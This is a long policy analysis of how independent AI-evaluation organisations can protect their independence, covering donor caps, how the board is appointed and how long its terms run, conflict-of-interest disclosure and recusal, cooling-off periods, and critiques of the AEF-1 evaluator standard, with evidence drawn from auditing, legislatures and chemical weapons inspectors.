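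Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. They may want to avoid hundreds of other requests for money, or they may work for a government that dislikes the assessor. The assessor can offer to keep a donor's name from the public and have an outside accountant complete the declaration with the donor. The accountant then tells the board only which group the gift belongs to, which also prevents the board from doing the donor any favours.

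When nobody will reveal a gift's source even to the accountant, the assessor should assume that all such gifts come from one donor, who may belong to its largest known group. Notice 2017-73 suggested treating all anonymous gifts to a charity as if they came from one person. An assessor with a $10 million budget and three untraceable gifts of $400,000 would count them as one donor giving 12%. If its largest known group gives 15%, that group's true share could be anywhere from 15% to 27%, so the assessor cannot honestly claim to meet a 20% cap. It could limit untraceable gifts to a small total, such as 2% of its budget.

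Mapping also involves collecting information about people who never agreed to it, such as a donor's spouse or children. The assessor rarely needs to publish their names. It can publish group totals, the test used to join each group and the combined share of funding from each developer's employees. It can keep the family details in a file that only the accountant and the appeals panel can open. A donor who objects to being joined with an estranged brother can then appeal to the panel in private.

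## Choosing the board and limiting its terms

A donor who respects every funding limit can still steer an assessor through its board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and settles disputes over whether to publish a report. Anyone who can fill a majority of its seats controls those decisions, even without giving the assessor any money.

### Nominating and appointing

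The person who draws up a shortlist often has more influence than the body that makes the appointment. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call for the UN's scientific panel on AI and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. Governments therefore vote on a list with as many names as seats. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. The Inquirer reported that a US official objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen.

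An assessor can avoid this by having a nominating committee propose at least two candidates for each seat, with written reasons, and letting someone else choose between them. Donors, developers and the assessor's own chief executive should stay off the committee.

The sitting board, the members, a public authority or several outside bodies can appoint new board members. A board that picks its own successors keeps outsiders away, but it can also preserve a shared outlook for decades. Elections by members favour whoever joins. For example, the fellows of ForHumanity, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI, elected the chief executive of the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI to its board, according to the firm (BABL AI, 2024). An auditor knows the work well but also benefits from rules that auditors find comfortable.

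Dividing the appointments among several bodies is harder to organise, but it makes the board much harder to capture. A national academy of sciences, a consumer group and an association of insurers could each fill three of nine seats. No single body could then appoint a majority, however long it waited. Two could do so together, so the affiliation map should cover appointing bodies as well as donors.

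### Reserved seats

Reserved board seats, often used to bring in people who would otherwise have no say, can also give the companies under assessment a vote. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists board members from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside others from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities. That mix is reasonable for a forum that brings companies and civil society groups together, but if an assessor had the same board, the developers it tested would help to choose its chief executive.

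Developers can contribute their knowledge without voting. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests an industry advisory council and a separate civil society council, both of which would comment on the experts' drafts.

Apollo Research reserves seats for the opposite purpose. When it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, it set aside one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders. Apollo Research (2026) announced that if the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations, which matters now that Apollo has investors. But they will hold a third of the votes at either size, so the other directors can outvote them. A designer who wants mission directors to have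 blocking power should require their consent for specific decisions, such as withholding a report or dismissing the head of evaluations.

### Length of term and renewal

A single nine-year term lets a director serve as long as three renewable three-year terms would, but without needing the appointer's approval to stay. Under the renewable terms, the director needs that approval twice and has a reason to avoid offending the appointer as each decision approaches. The appointer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because directors can see which of their colleagues it renewed.

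Experts on the EU's scientific panel under the AI Act depend more on the body that appoints them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives them two-year terms and sets no limit on renewals, so an expert who wants to serve for eight years needs the European Commission to renew the appointment three times.

A long single term also has drawbacks. A poor choice stays for years, and some good candidates won't commit themselves for that long. Someone chosen in 2026 for a close knowledge of current models would still be on the board in 2035, when that knowledge may be out of date. Shorter single terms, of five or six years, still mean that members don't depend on anyone for renewal, but they give each appointer more seats to fill. Another option is to allow one renewal and have someone other than the original appointer decide on it.

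### One appointer and nine seats

Suppose a minister appoints all nine directors of an assessor, holds office for four years and never has to replace a director early. If the directors' terms last *L* years and expire as evenly as possible, the minister can make about 9 × 4 / *L* appointments.

| Length of staggered term | Terms that end each year | Seats filled after two years | Seats filled after four years |
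|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six years | 1 and 2 alternately | 3 | 6 |
| Nine years | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Five seats make a majority. With three-year terms, the minister fills six seats within two years, so staggering alone gives little protection when terms are short. With six-year terms, the minister gains a majority in the third year if two terms end in the first year, or in the fourth if only one does. Nine-year terms leave the minister one seat short of a majority.

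Eight-year terms almost achieve this, but with nine seats, two terms must end in the same year. A minister in office that year fills five seats. Nine-year terms without staggering would be worse, because whoever held office when they all ended would fill the whole board.

To start the rotation, the first directors can draw lots for terms of one to nine years, but a single appointer would still choose the entire first board.

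#### What early resignations do

Under the nine-year design, the minister gets a majority if even one of the five directors whom the minister did not expect to replace resigns. If each of those five has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay for four years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The minister therefore has about a 64% chance of getting a majority in that time. If each director's yearly chance of leaving is 2%, the minister's chance is about 33%.

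People in this field sometimes leave early. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, lost two trustees between December 2023 and April 2024, leaving three, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Jason Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano took a senior post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The remaining trustees elect replacements, so the departures did not let anyone outside the trust fill the seats.

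An appointer can also cause vacancies, by making the work unpleasant or by finding a troublesome director a better job. Many boards require a replacement to serve only the rest of the departed director's term. This keeps appointments on schedule, but the appointer still fills an extra seat until that term ends. It is safer to let the remaining directors fill early vacancies from a reserve list that the nominating committee drew up beforehand. The EU panel also has a reserve list, but the Commission chooses the replacements from it.

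Fixed terms don't protect a board if the appointer can change its size. A minister who has filled four of nine seats can create and fill two more, and will then have appointed six of eleven directors, a majority. The founding documents should set the number of seats and delay any change until the current appointer has left office.

Dividing appointments among several bodies withstands all of this better. If three bodies each appoint three directors and fill their own vacancies, resignations can't give any of them more than three seats. Long single terms are still useful, because directors who can't be reappointed don't have to please the body that chose them.

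### Removal and later employment

A secure term gives a director little protection if the appointer can end it at will. Grounds for removal should be narrow and factual, such as incapacity, repeated absence, serious misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest. "Loss of confidence" is too broad, because a director can lose the appointer's confidence by publishing an unwelcome report.

The people who decide should not be the people who appoint. The EU's regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who no longer meets its conditions, which include independence, impartiality and confidentiality. A ban on contracts with AI providers is easy to apply, but impartiality leaves more room for argument, and the Commission appoints, renews and dismisses the same people. The UN resolution has no removal procedure at all. That prevents nobody from trying to remove a member, and it gives a member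 under pressure no rules to rely on. (Dismissal by governments needs further protections, which belong with the other forms of political pressure.)

A director who cannot seek another term may still hope for a job with an AI developer. The EU regulation bars experts from working for AI providers, or having contracts with them that could affect their independence, but only during their term. Morse and colleagues would exclude people with current ties to industry or government but admit former employees. Neither rule would stop someone from joining a developer right after leaving the panel. An assessor can ask directors, when they join, to agree to wait two years after leaving before working for a developer, though it may have to pay them more. Assessment staff, who depend on a salary, need a separate cooling-off rule.

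A founding document could combine these choices as follows:

> The board has nine directors. Three outside bodies each appoint three directors, choosing from at least two candidates proposed by the nominating committee for each seat. Directors serve a single term of nine years, and one term ends each year. If a director leaves early, the remaining directors choose a replacement from the reserve list for the rest of that term. Six of the other eight directors may remove a director for incapacity, repeated absence, serious misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest, after a hearing and with published reasons. For two years after leaving, no director may accept pay or equity from a developer that the assessor has examined.

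### How the UN and EU panels compare

The UN panel writes reports for governments worldwide, and the EU panel helps the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts in June.

| Rule | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 | At most 60 |
| Appointment | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | European Commission, after an open call |
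| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Renewal | The resolution has no rule | Allowed without a stated limit; the chair and vice-chair may renew once |
| Nationality | At most two members from one country | One to three from each EU or participating neighbouring country, if suitable people apply; at least four-fifths from these countries overall |
| Affiliation | At most two members with the same affiliation; no UN employees | No employee of an AI provider, and no contract with one that could affect independence |

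The EU's four-fifths requirement leaves at most 12 of its 60 expert seats for people from the rest of the world. The UN's nationality limit is more restrictive than it looks, given where AI researchers work. Germany and the United States each had two nominees, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, even though their AI industries are very different.

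Under the UN affiliation rule, a developer could have two employees on the panel, or 5% of its members. The EU rule excludes developers' employees but doesn't limit how many experts one university or institute may supply. Neither rule would prevent the selection of ten members from ten institutes that all depend on the same donor.

Neither panel has staggered terms. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says the UN panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so all their seats come up together. Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably recommend every member of the next panel. The General Assembly can decide the panel's future earlier, in a review at its 2027–28 session, and could use that review to stagger terms, for example by having the next members draw lots for 14 one-year, 13 two-year and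 13 three-year terms. The EU panel's experts all serve the same two-year term, so a Commission with a five-year mandate can choose a full panel at least twice.

Before the UN adopted its rules, Morse and colleagues proposed that a council of 40 governments approve 15 to 20 experts for renewable two-year terms. The same council could also have rewritten the experts' annual report by a two-thirds majority. They argue, plausibly, that governments take a report more seriously when they have had a part in it. But experts who wanted another term would have had to defend their text against the governments that decided whether to reappoint them.

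### Board rules at nonprofit assessors

The leading nonprofit assessors publish less about their boards than about their money. METR's main information page describes its funding and conflict-of-interest policy but gives no rules for appointing directors or limiting their terms. Its tax return for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists one unpaid person with the title of director, Adam Gleave, who runs another assessor, FAR.AI. Officers can also sit on a board, so these titles don't show how many people were on METR's board that year.

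Brundage said at AVERI's launch that its board consists of its founder and two other people, but he didn't give the length of their terms. Apollo's announcement doesn't specify how long its mission directors serve or who will choose the next one. GovAI's *Team* lists four directors of the AI governance research centre, also without terms. All four have their main posts elsewhere, which at least separates the board from the management.

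Publishing such rules is not difficult. Neuromatch, a small science nonprofit, states in *Governance* that its directors serve staggered terms, with a limit on how many each may serve. The AI assessors may have similar provisions in their bylaws, but until they publish them, outsiders can't tell whether a director who resists a donor or founder is secure for years or could soon be removed.

### Evidence on rotation

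#### Legislatures and company boards

US state legislatures provide the best-known evidence on the effects of term limits. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002, when limits had begun to force members out in 11 of them. The limits had almost no effect on the kind of people who won office. According to the legislators, however, they shifted power from party leaders and committee chairs towards governors and government agencies. Researchers agree less about whether legislative staff and lobbyists also gained power.

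The survey recorded perceptions, and the states had not adopted limits at random. Still, the explanation is plausible because new members know less than the officials they are supposed to supervise. An assessor's chief executive would have the same advantage over a board whose members were replaced every three years.

Long service also has drawbacks. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that company performance first rose and then fell as directors' average tenure grew. The paper also examined sudden deaths of outside directors, because nobody had timed those departures. Share prices tended to rise when a death brought average tenure closer to the best-performing level, and to fall when it moved tenure further away. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because struggling companies keep their directors longer. But share prices don't measure independence, and the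 findings support moderate tenure more than any particular limit.

#### Auditors

Regulators have applied rotation to auditors more than to anyone else. EU Regulation 537/2014 generally limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, though a public tender can extend this. It also requires the lead partner to change after seven years.

The evidence for changing the partner is fairly encouraging. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records to show that auditors required corrections before companies published their accounts more frequently in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner has a reason to be careful because a successor will soon read the files, and the successor has no past decisions to defend.

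Changing the whole audit firm costs more. In the US General Accounting Office's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), most large audit firms estimated that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones. These firms had an obvious interest in giving a high estimate, though a new firm does have to learn the client's business.

Rotation alone did not stop false reports in Gujarat, where each plant also chose and paid its next auditor.

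#### Chemical weapons inspectors

The closest precedent for limiting the tenure of technical assessors comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify that states comply with the ban. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years. The rule covers nearly all professional staff but exempts language and clerical staff (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*).

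In 2023 the limit removed 35 inspectors, 21 of whom led inspection teams, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The timing was bad because the pandemic had left junior inspectors with fewer chances to gain experience. Member states had already acknowledged in a decision (OPCW, 2023) that the tenure policy might limit the staff's ability to carry out their mandate.

States have responded with one exception after another:

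- A 2011 decision let the director-general extend contracts beyond seven years until April 2016. The OPCW called it "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future".
- From 2014 states allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors, and they renewed the permission four times. Under the 2024 version, a rehired inspector may stay for up to three years, and only if no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may fill at most 20% of inspector posts.
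- In 2023 states let the director-general extend the tenure of up to ten staff members, one year at a time, for a maximum of three years.
- In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) opened up to 20 posts at a time to former staff, normally after a break of three years. Someone rehired in this way can serve another seven years, for a total of 14.

The last of these had failed in 2023. Gordon and Ward Neiman report that some states feared rehiring former staff would further disadvantage regions with few people in the organisation. A tenure limit also distributes jobs, so people who expect the next vacancy will defend it whether or not it protects independence. The inspector exception was due for another review at the conference that opened in The Hague on 23 November 2026, which the Times of Oman covered in *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026).

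These decisions are good evidence of the drawbacks of term limits for technical staff, but they include no data on the benefits, such as whether inspectors became more lenient the longer they stayed. They also suggest that terms should end in different years for staff as well as for boards. The 2011 exception expired in 2016, seven years before the wave of departures in 2023. If the organisation hired many replacements at once in 2016, their terms would have run out together, though this explanation isn't in the decisions.

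### The small pool of experts

Term limits require a board to keep finding new members, and few people are qualified in AI assessment. David Duvenaud advises both AVERI and Apollo Research, whose *About* page lists him on its team. The team page of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, includes the heads of METR and Transluce and the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Christiano left Anthropic's trust for the US AI Safety Institute and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with past or present ties to a developer, a funder or another assessor would leave out many of the people who understand the work best.

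The shortage of experts is a stronger argument against short terms than against term limits in general. A nine-seat board with single three-year terms needs 27 people over nine years, while one with single nine-year terms needs nine. Longer terms give an appointer fewer seats to fill and draw on fewer experts.

A board doesn't need nine AI researchers either. It has to understand the findings well enough to question them, but its work is mostly hiring, budgets and disputes. Three or four technical directors could sit with people who have run an audit firm, a hospital regulator or a court. These non-technical directors are easier to find, and fewer of them will want a job at an AI company. The UN's 2,600 candidates suggest that many people are willing to serve, but the figure doesn't show how many are both expert and unconnected.

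An assessor can rotate its testers as auditors do, rather than follow the inspectors' model. After three or four years, the lead evaluator for one developer moves to another developer, and a colleague who has already worked on the first developer's systems takes over. The assessor keeps the expertise, and each lead knows that someone else will soon see the files.

### Founders, executives and advisers who stay

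The state legislatures' experience suggests that term limits on directors can strengthen whoever has no limit. At an assessor, that is usually the founder or chief executive, who knows the donors, the developers and the history of past disputes. AVERI's founder also holds one of the three seats on the board that supervises him, which is common in a new organisation. If only the other two seats rotated, he would gain influence each time a director was replaced.

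An assessor can give its chief executive a fixed-term contract, such as five years with one renewal, and let the executive attend board meetings without a vote. The board needs a secretary or legal adviser who answers to it alone, so that new directors don't learn everything from the chief executive they oversee. Having outgoing and incoming directors overlap for a few months also helps and adds little expense.

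Permanent staff have similar power at both public panels. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel's secretariat sits inside a UN office with its own policy mandate. They object to how the UN discloses members' interests and want a firewall between that office and the scientific work. At the EU panel, the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission also picks the experts for each task after consulting the chair. Experts can start a warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests. Under these rules, an expert could serve a full term and receive little paid work.

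Honorary titles last longest. GovAI still lists its founder, now a senior director at Google DeepMind, as an affiliate, along with three other Google DeepMind employees. Affiliates may have no say in the centre's work, and former colleagues are often worth listening to. But if four Google DeepMind employees held titles at a body that assessed the company, readers would want to know what the titles involved. Advisory roles should expire after two or three years unless the board renews them, and should end when the adviser joins a company that the assessor examines.

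## Disclosing conflicts and removing people from decisions

Even with a well-chosen board, an assessor can publish a biased report if the person who ran the tests owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there. Disclosure means telling the assessor or its readers about such an interest, and recusal means taking the person off the work. AI assessors use both, but they differ on which interests they treat as conflicts and when disclosure is enough.

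### A working procedure

Everyone who can change the result should declare their interests, including testers, contractors, the people who edit the report and the board members who approve it. *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025), a policy of the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab, also covers employees who negotiate agreements with outside partners. AI assessors should cover negotiators too, because one who agrees to only nine days of access to a model may limit the findings more than any tester does.

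The declaration should ask about:

- shares, options and other stakes in the developer or its competitors, including those held by the person's household;
- jobs and consulting for any of these companies in the past four years;
- job offers and job talks, including any recruiter's message the person has answered;
- relatives and close friends who work for these companies or own large stakes in them;
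- anything else that would give a reasonable outsider materially less trust in the report.

The four-year period matches PNAS's 48 months, but shares count for as long as someone holds them. The last question adapts METR's test and should catch interests that nobody thought to list. Staff should declare their interests before they join an assessment and again before publication, and report any change within two working days, since talks about a new job can begin partway through.

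The head of the assessment should not review the declarations, because that person has a deadline and needs the staff. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) tells researchers to raise possible conflicts with people such as the head of their department or a conflict of interest officer. A small assessor could use an outside lawyer, or a board member with no ties to the developer. The reviewer writes down each decision and the reason for it, and could start from these defaults:

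| Interest | Default response |
|---|---|
| Shares held only through a diversified fund | None |
| Job or consulting for the developer that ended two to four years ago, with no stake kept | Publish it with the findings |
| The same, but ended within the past two years | Recusal, though the person may answer colleagues' factual questions |
| Sibling, parent or close friend who works for the developer | Publish it without the name, and have a colleague check the person's judgement calls; recusal if the relative worked on the system |
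| Direct shares or options in the developer or a competitor, held by the person or their household | Sell them before starting, or recusal |
| Job talks with the developer or a competitor | Recusal from the first reply, and a recheck of earlier work |
| A competitor owns a minority stake in the assessor | Publish its size and the rights attached, and have another assessor check the findings |
| The developer controls the assessor, or payment depends on the result | Refuse the work |

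The time limits are a matter of judgement. A case should move down the table when the person has a larger stake in the result, or when colleagues and readers cannot check the work.

The lead tester at Tern, the invented nonprofit that examined the developer Quillon, might earn $200,000 a year and own $100,000 of Quillon shares. A report that moved the share price by 10% would change the value of those shares by $10,000, whereas a job at Quillon for three times the salary would pay an extra $400,000 a year. A disclosure form that covered shares but not job talks would reveal only the smaller interest.

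### What AEF-1 and the forum's letter require

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025 with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Adan and colleagues summarise its general conditions as sufficient access, computing power and time, and the evaluator's control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

Under section 2.2 of the standard, the "system provider", meaning the developer under assessment, must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions follow, for example about competitors' equity stakes and staff with a second employer.

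The September 2026 letter from AI Evaluator Forum members and other signatories sets a higher bar for embedded evaluators than AEF-1. It rules out some arrangements that evaluators are only expected to disclose under AEF-1. Its first condition is that frontier companies rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. At a minimum, the companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no reward may depend on the findings. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the letter. The condition has no specific rule on personal interests, such as staff members' job offers or shares, so these fall under its general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

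### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has loopholes that ordinary academic policies closed long ago. Most of the criticisms are right about the checklist, but they are weaker against the standard as a whole because the general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant conflict, including conflicts not on the checklist.

#### Recent employment and consulting

The checklist covers only staff who work "simultaneously" for the developer or a rival, so someone who resigned last month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the document describing its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

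Neither example shows that anyone slanted a finding, and both histories are public. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 arguably already requires evaluators to disclose a recent job if it is relevant, but people tend to answer only the questions on a form. The forum could fix this by replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years".

#### Job offers

The same wording doesn't cover job talks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shortly before the company's planned sale of shares to the public. An evaluator on this assessment was in job talks, which METR disclosed in its notes on the process even though the checklist didn't require it.

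The disclosure was honest, but readers could do little with it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusions depended on judgement that outsiders could not check. Readers also could not tell which way a job candidate might lean, because Anthropic might have preferred a low estimate, since fast acceleration alarms regulators, or a high one, since it attracts investors.

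US law is stricter with federal officials, who generally commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. An AI assessment body could take an evaluator off the team when job talks begin and have a colleague recheck the evaluator's work so far. If nobody else has the necessary skills, the body can ask the evaluator to postpone the talks until after publication.

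#### Competitor ownership

Section 2.2 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's rivals, who may gain from a harsh report. Under that section, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The standard does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake. By comparison, two US heart associations count a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

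OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The forum's letter would rule out ownership by any frontier company, but it's unclear whether a small stake counts as ownership.

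OpenAI agreed to the arrangement, which counts in its favour, but its consent protects OpenAI more than the public. Goodfire has a reason to be hard on OpenAI, because its investor Anthropic is a competitor, and a reason to be lenient, because it may want to be invited back. These pressures may not cancel out. Goodfire could publish the size of Anthropic's stake and any board seat, veto or right to information that comes with it. It should also stop its investors from seeing what it learns inside OpenAI. Recusing individual staff would not help, because the whole organisation has the conflict.

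#### Relatives and friends

The standard covers direct equity held by a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" or a dependent. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organisation that evaluates it. No question on the checklist would reveal this. Berkeley Lab uses the broader term "near relative" and bars staff from a substantial role in an agreement, even as advisers, if they know such a relative has a significant interest in it.

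One reason to keep the list of relatives covered short is that staff may not know what their siblings own, and their siblings never agreed to disclose it. But staff usually know where their siblings work. An assessor could ask staff about shares held within their household, and about other relatives' jobs and known large stakes. In a small field where many people share houses and offices, it should also ask about close friends.

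#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The control test in section 2.2 applies to the developer, so it would not cover a donor who merely owns the developer's shares. The general duty to disclose would apply if the evaluator knew about the stake and thought it relevant, but nothing requires the evaluator to ask donors about their stakes.

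An assessor's funding cap requires it to group connected donors. It can ask the largest groups about their investments and publish any big stake in the company it is assessing. Making every small donor list their investments would be excessive.

### How four policies compare

| | Money from AI companies | Personal interests | What the policy publishes or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No funding from AI companies or their employees; accepts free tokens | Would a reasonable outsider who knew every detail have materially less trust? | Mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports |
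| Transluce | Allowed, with limits | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent | Publishes the share of revenue from developers and their employees, and relevant conflicts with each evaluation |
| Apollo Research | Fees at fair market value | Recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | No pay that depends on the outcome, and no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
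| GovAI, policy from its time under Effective Ventures | No donations from for-profit organisations | Recusal for moderate or strong conflicts | People with strong conflicts may not offer opinions or other input |

Transluce has the clearest minimum for recusal, and its policy covers board members and supervised contractors as well as employees. The policy also allows a milder response than recusal, which is to scrutinize a conflicted person's work more closely. METR's test can catch job discussions and friendships that a list of financial interests would miss, but it depends on METR correctly guessing how outsiders would react. Someone outside METR could judge this more reliably.

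Apollo Research's rule is easy to apply to shares. Whether it covers a possible job depends on what Apollo means by "financial interest", so the term is worth defining.

A recused person who stays in the room can still influence a decision without voting on it. GovAI is mainly a research centre, but its policy addresses this problem, which the others leave open, by banning input from recused people. When GovAI wrote the rule, its founder chaired its advisory board and also led a team at DeepMind. Assessors should copy the ban but allow written answers to factual questions, because a former employee of a developer may be the only person who knows what a particular log file records.

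### Cooling-off periods for staff

Recusal deals with a job offer that the assessor knows about, while a cooling-off period also covers the hope of an offer, because it delays the reward. The most relevant evidence comes from credit rating agencies. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who left to work for companies they had rated gave those companies higher ratings before the move than other agencies' ratings would suggest. They did not do the same for the other companies they covered. However, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts with accurate records. The prospect of outside jobs can therefore encourage good work in general and still bias an analyst's view of a particular employer.

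That suggests a narrow restriction, under which a departing evaluator could join any company except those they had assessed in the past year. New evaluators could be recused from assessing a former employer for two years but remain free to assess other companies, which fits Brundage and colleagues' proposal for cooling-off periods in both directions. Those with unvested shares in a former employer should stay recused for as long as they hold them.

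Restrictions on where staff can work after they leave are hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a job. An assessor there could offer to pay departing evaluators to wait before joining an AI company. If three evaluators earning $200,000 left each year, six months' pay for each would cost $300,000 a year, or 3% of a $10 million budget. Evaluators could still decline the offer, since an AI company may pay more.

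The assessor can review a departing employee's work whether or not the employee waits before joining a company they assessed. US law requires a credit rating agency to check whether a conflict influenced a rating if someone who worked on it joins the rated company within a year. An AI assessor could do the same, disclose that a member of the team had moved, and correct the report if necessary. It doesn't need the employee's permission to do this. The review comes too late to prevent a bad finding, but testers who expect their work to be reviewed have a reason to be careful.

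*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotating evaluators can reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. Rotation does less to address conflicts arising from a tester's shares or hopes of a job, which may remain after the assessor reassigns the tester.

Strict rules also shrink the pool of people who can do the work. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, argues that in specialised fields the best-qualified reviewers often have ties to applicants. Excluding them can leave panels that know little about the subject and judge proposals by prestige and polish. Similarly, an AI assessment team with no conflicts could be unable to tell when a developer's explanation makes no sense. This is a good reason to let conflicted experts explain systems, as long as someone else decides what the evidence means.

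### Why disclosure does not remove a conflict

After disclosing a conflict, the tester still owns the shares or wants the job. Readers know about the interest, but to correct for it they would also need to know how far, and in which direction, it pushed the result. Experiments suggest that people correct poorly for such conflicts, and that disclosure can make advisers more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the second incentive.

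| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by about $4. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, so their estimates still rose by about $1. They earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

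The participants were students in a short game, with no professional reputation to protect. An AI assessor that exaggerated could lose regulators' trust for years, so the increase in bias may well be smaller. The estimators' failure to discount enough is more worrying for AI, because someone reading a heavily redacted report is in much the same position as an estimator looking at a jar from across a table.

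Disclosure can also lead readers to discount a study too much. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named industry funding as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors discounted even rigorous industry trials. Readers could likewise discount a good AI assessment because of a conflict that had no effect on it.

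Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers declined it when they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Similarly, a tester who would have to publish a shareholding may sell it. Disclosure is unlikely to remove a conflict that comes from a spouse's job, because few people would end a career over one report.

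*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. An AI assessor could therefore have its outside reviewer write the conflict statement and send it to regulators before they meet the evaluators. The statement should also include what the assessor did about the conflict, such as having a second team repeat the test.

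### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI disclosed less than this when it published its preliminary report in July 2026. It named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from in-kind support, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture, but a reader could not tell whether a funder had paid for 5% of the panel's work or 80%.

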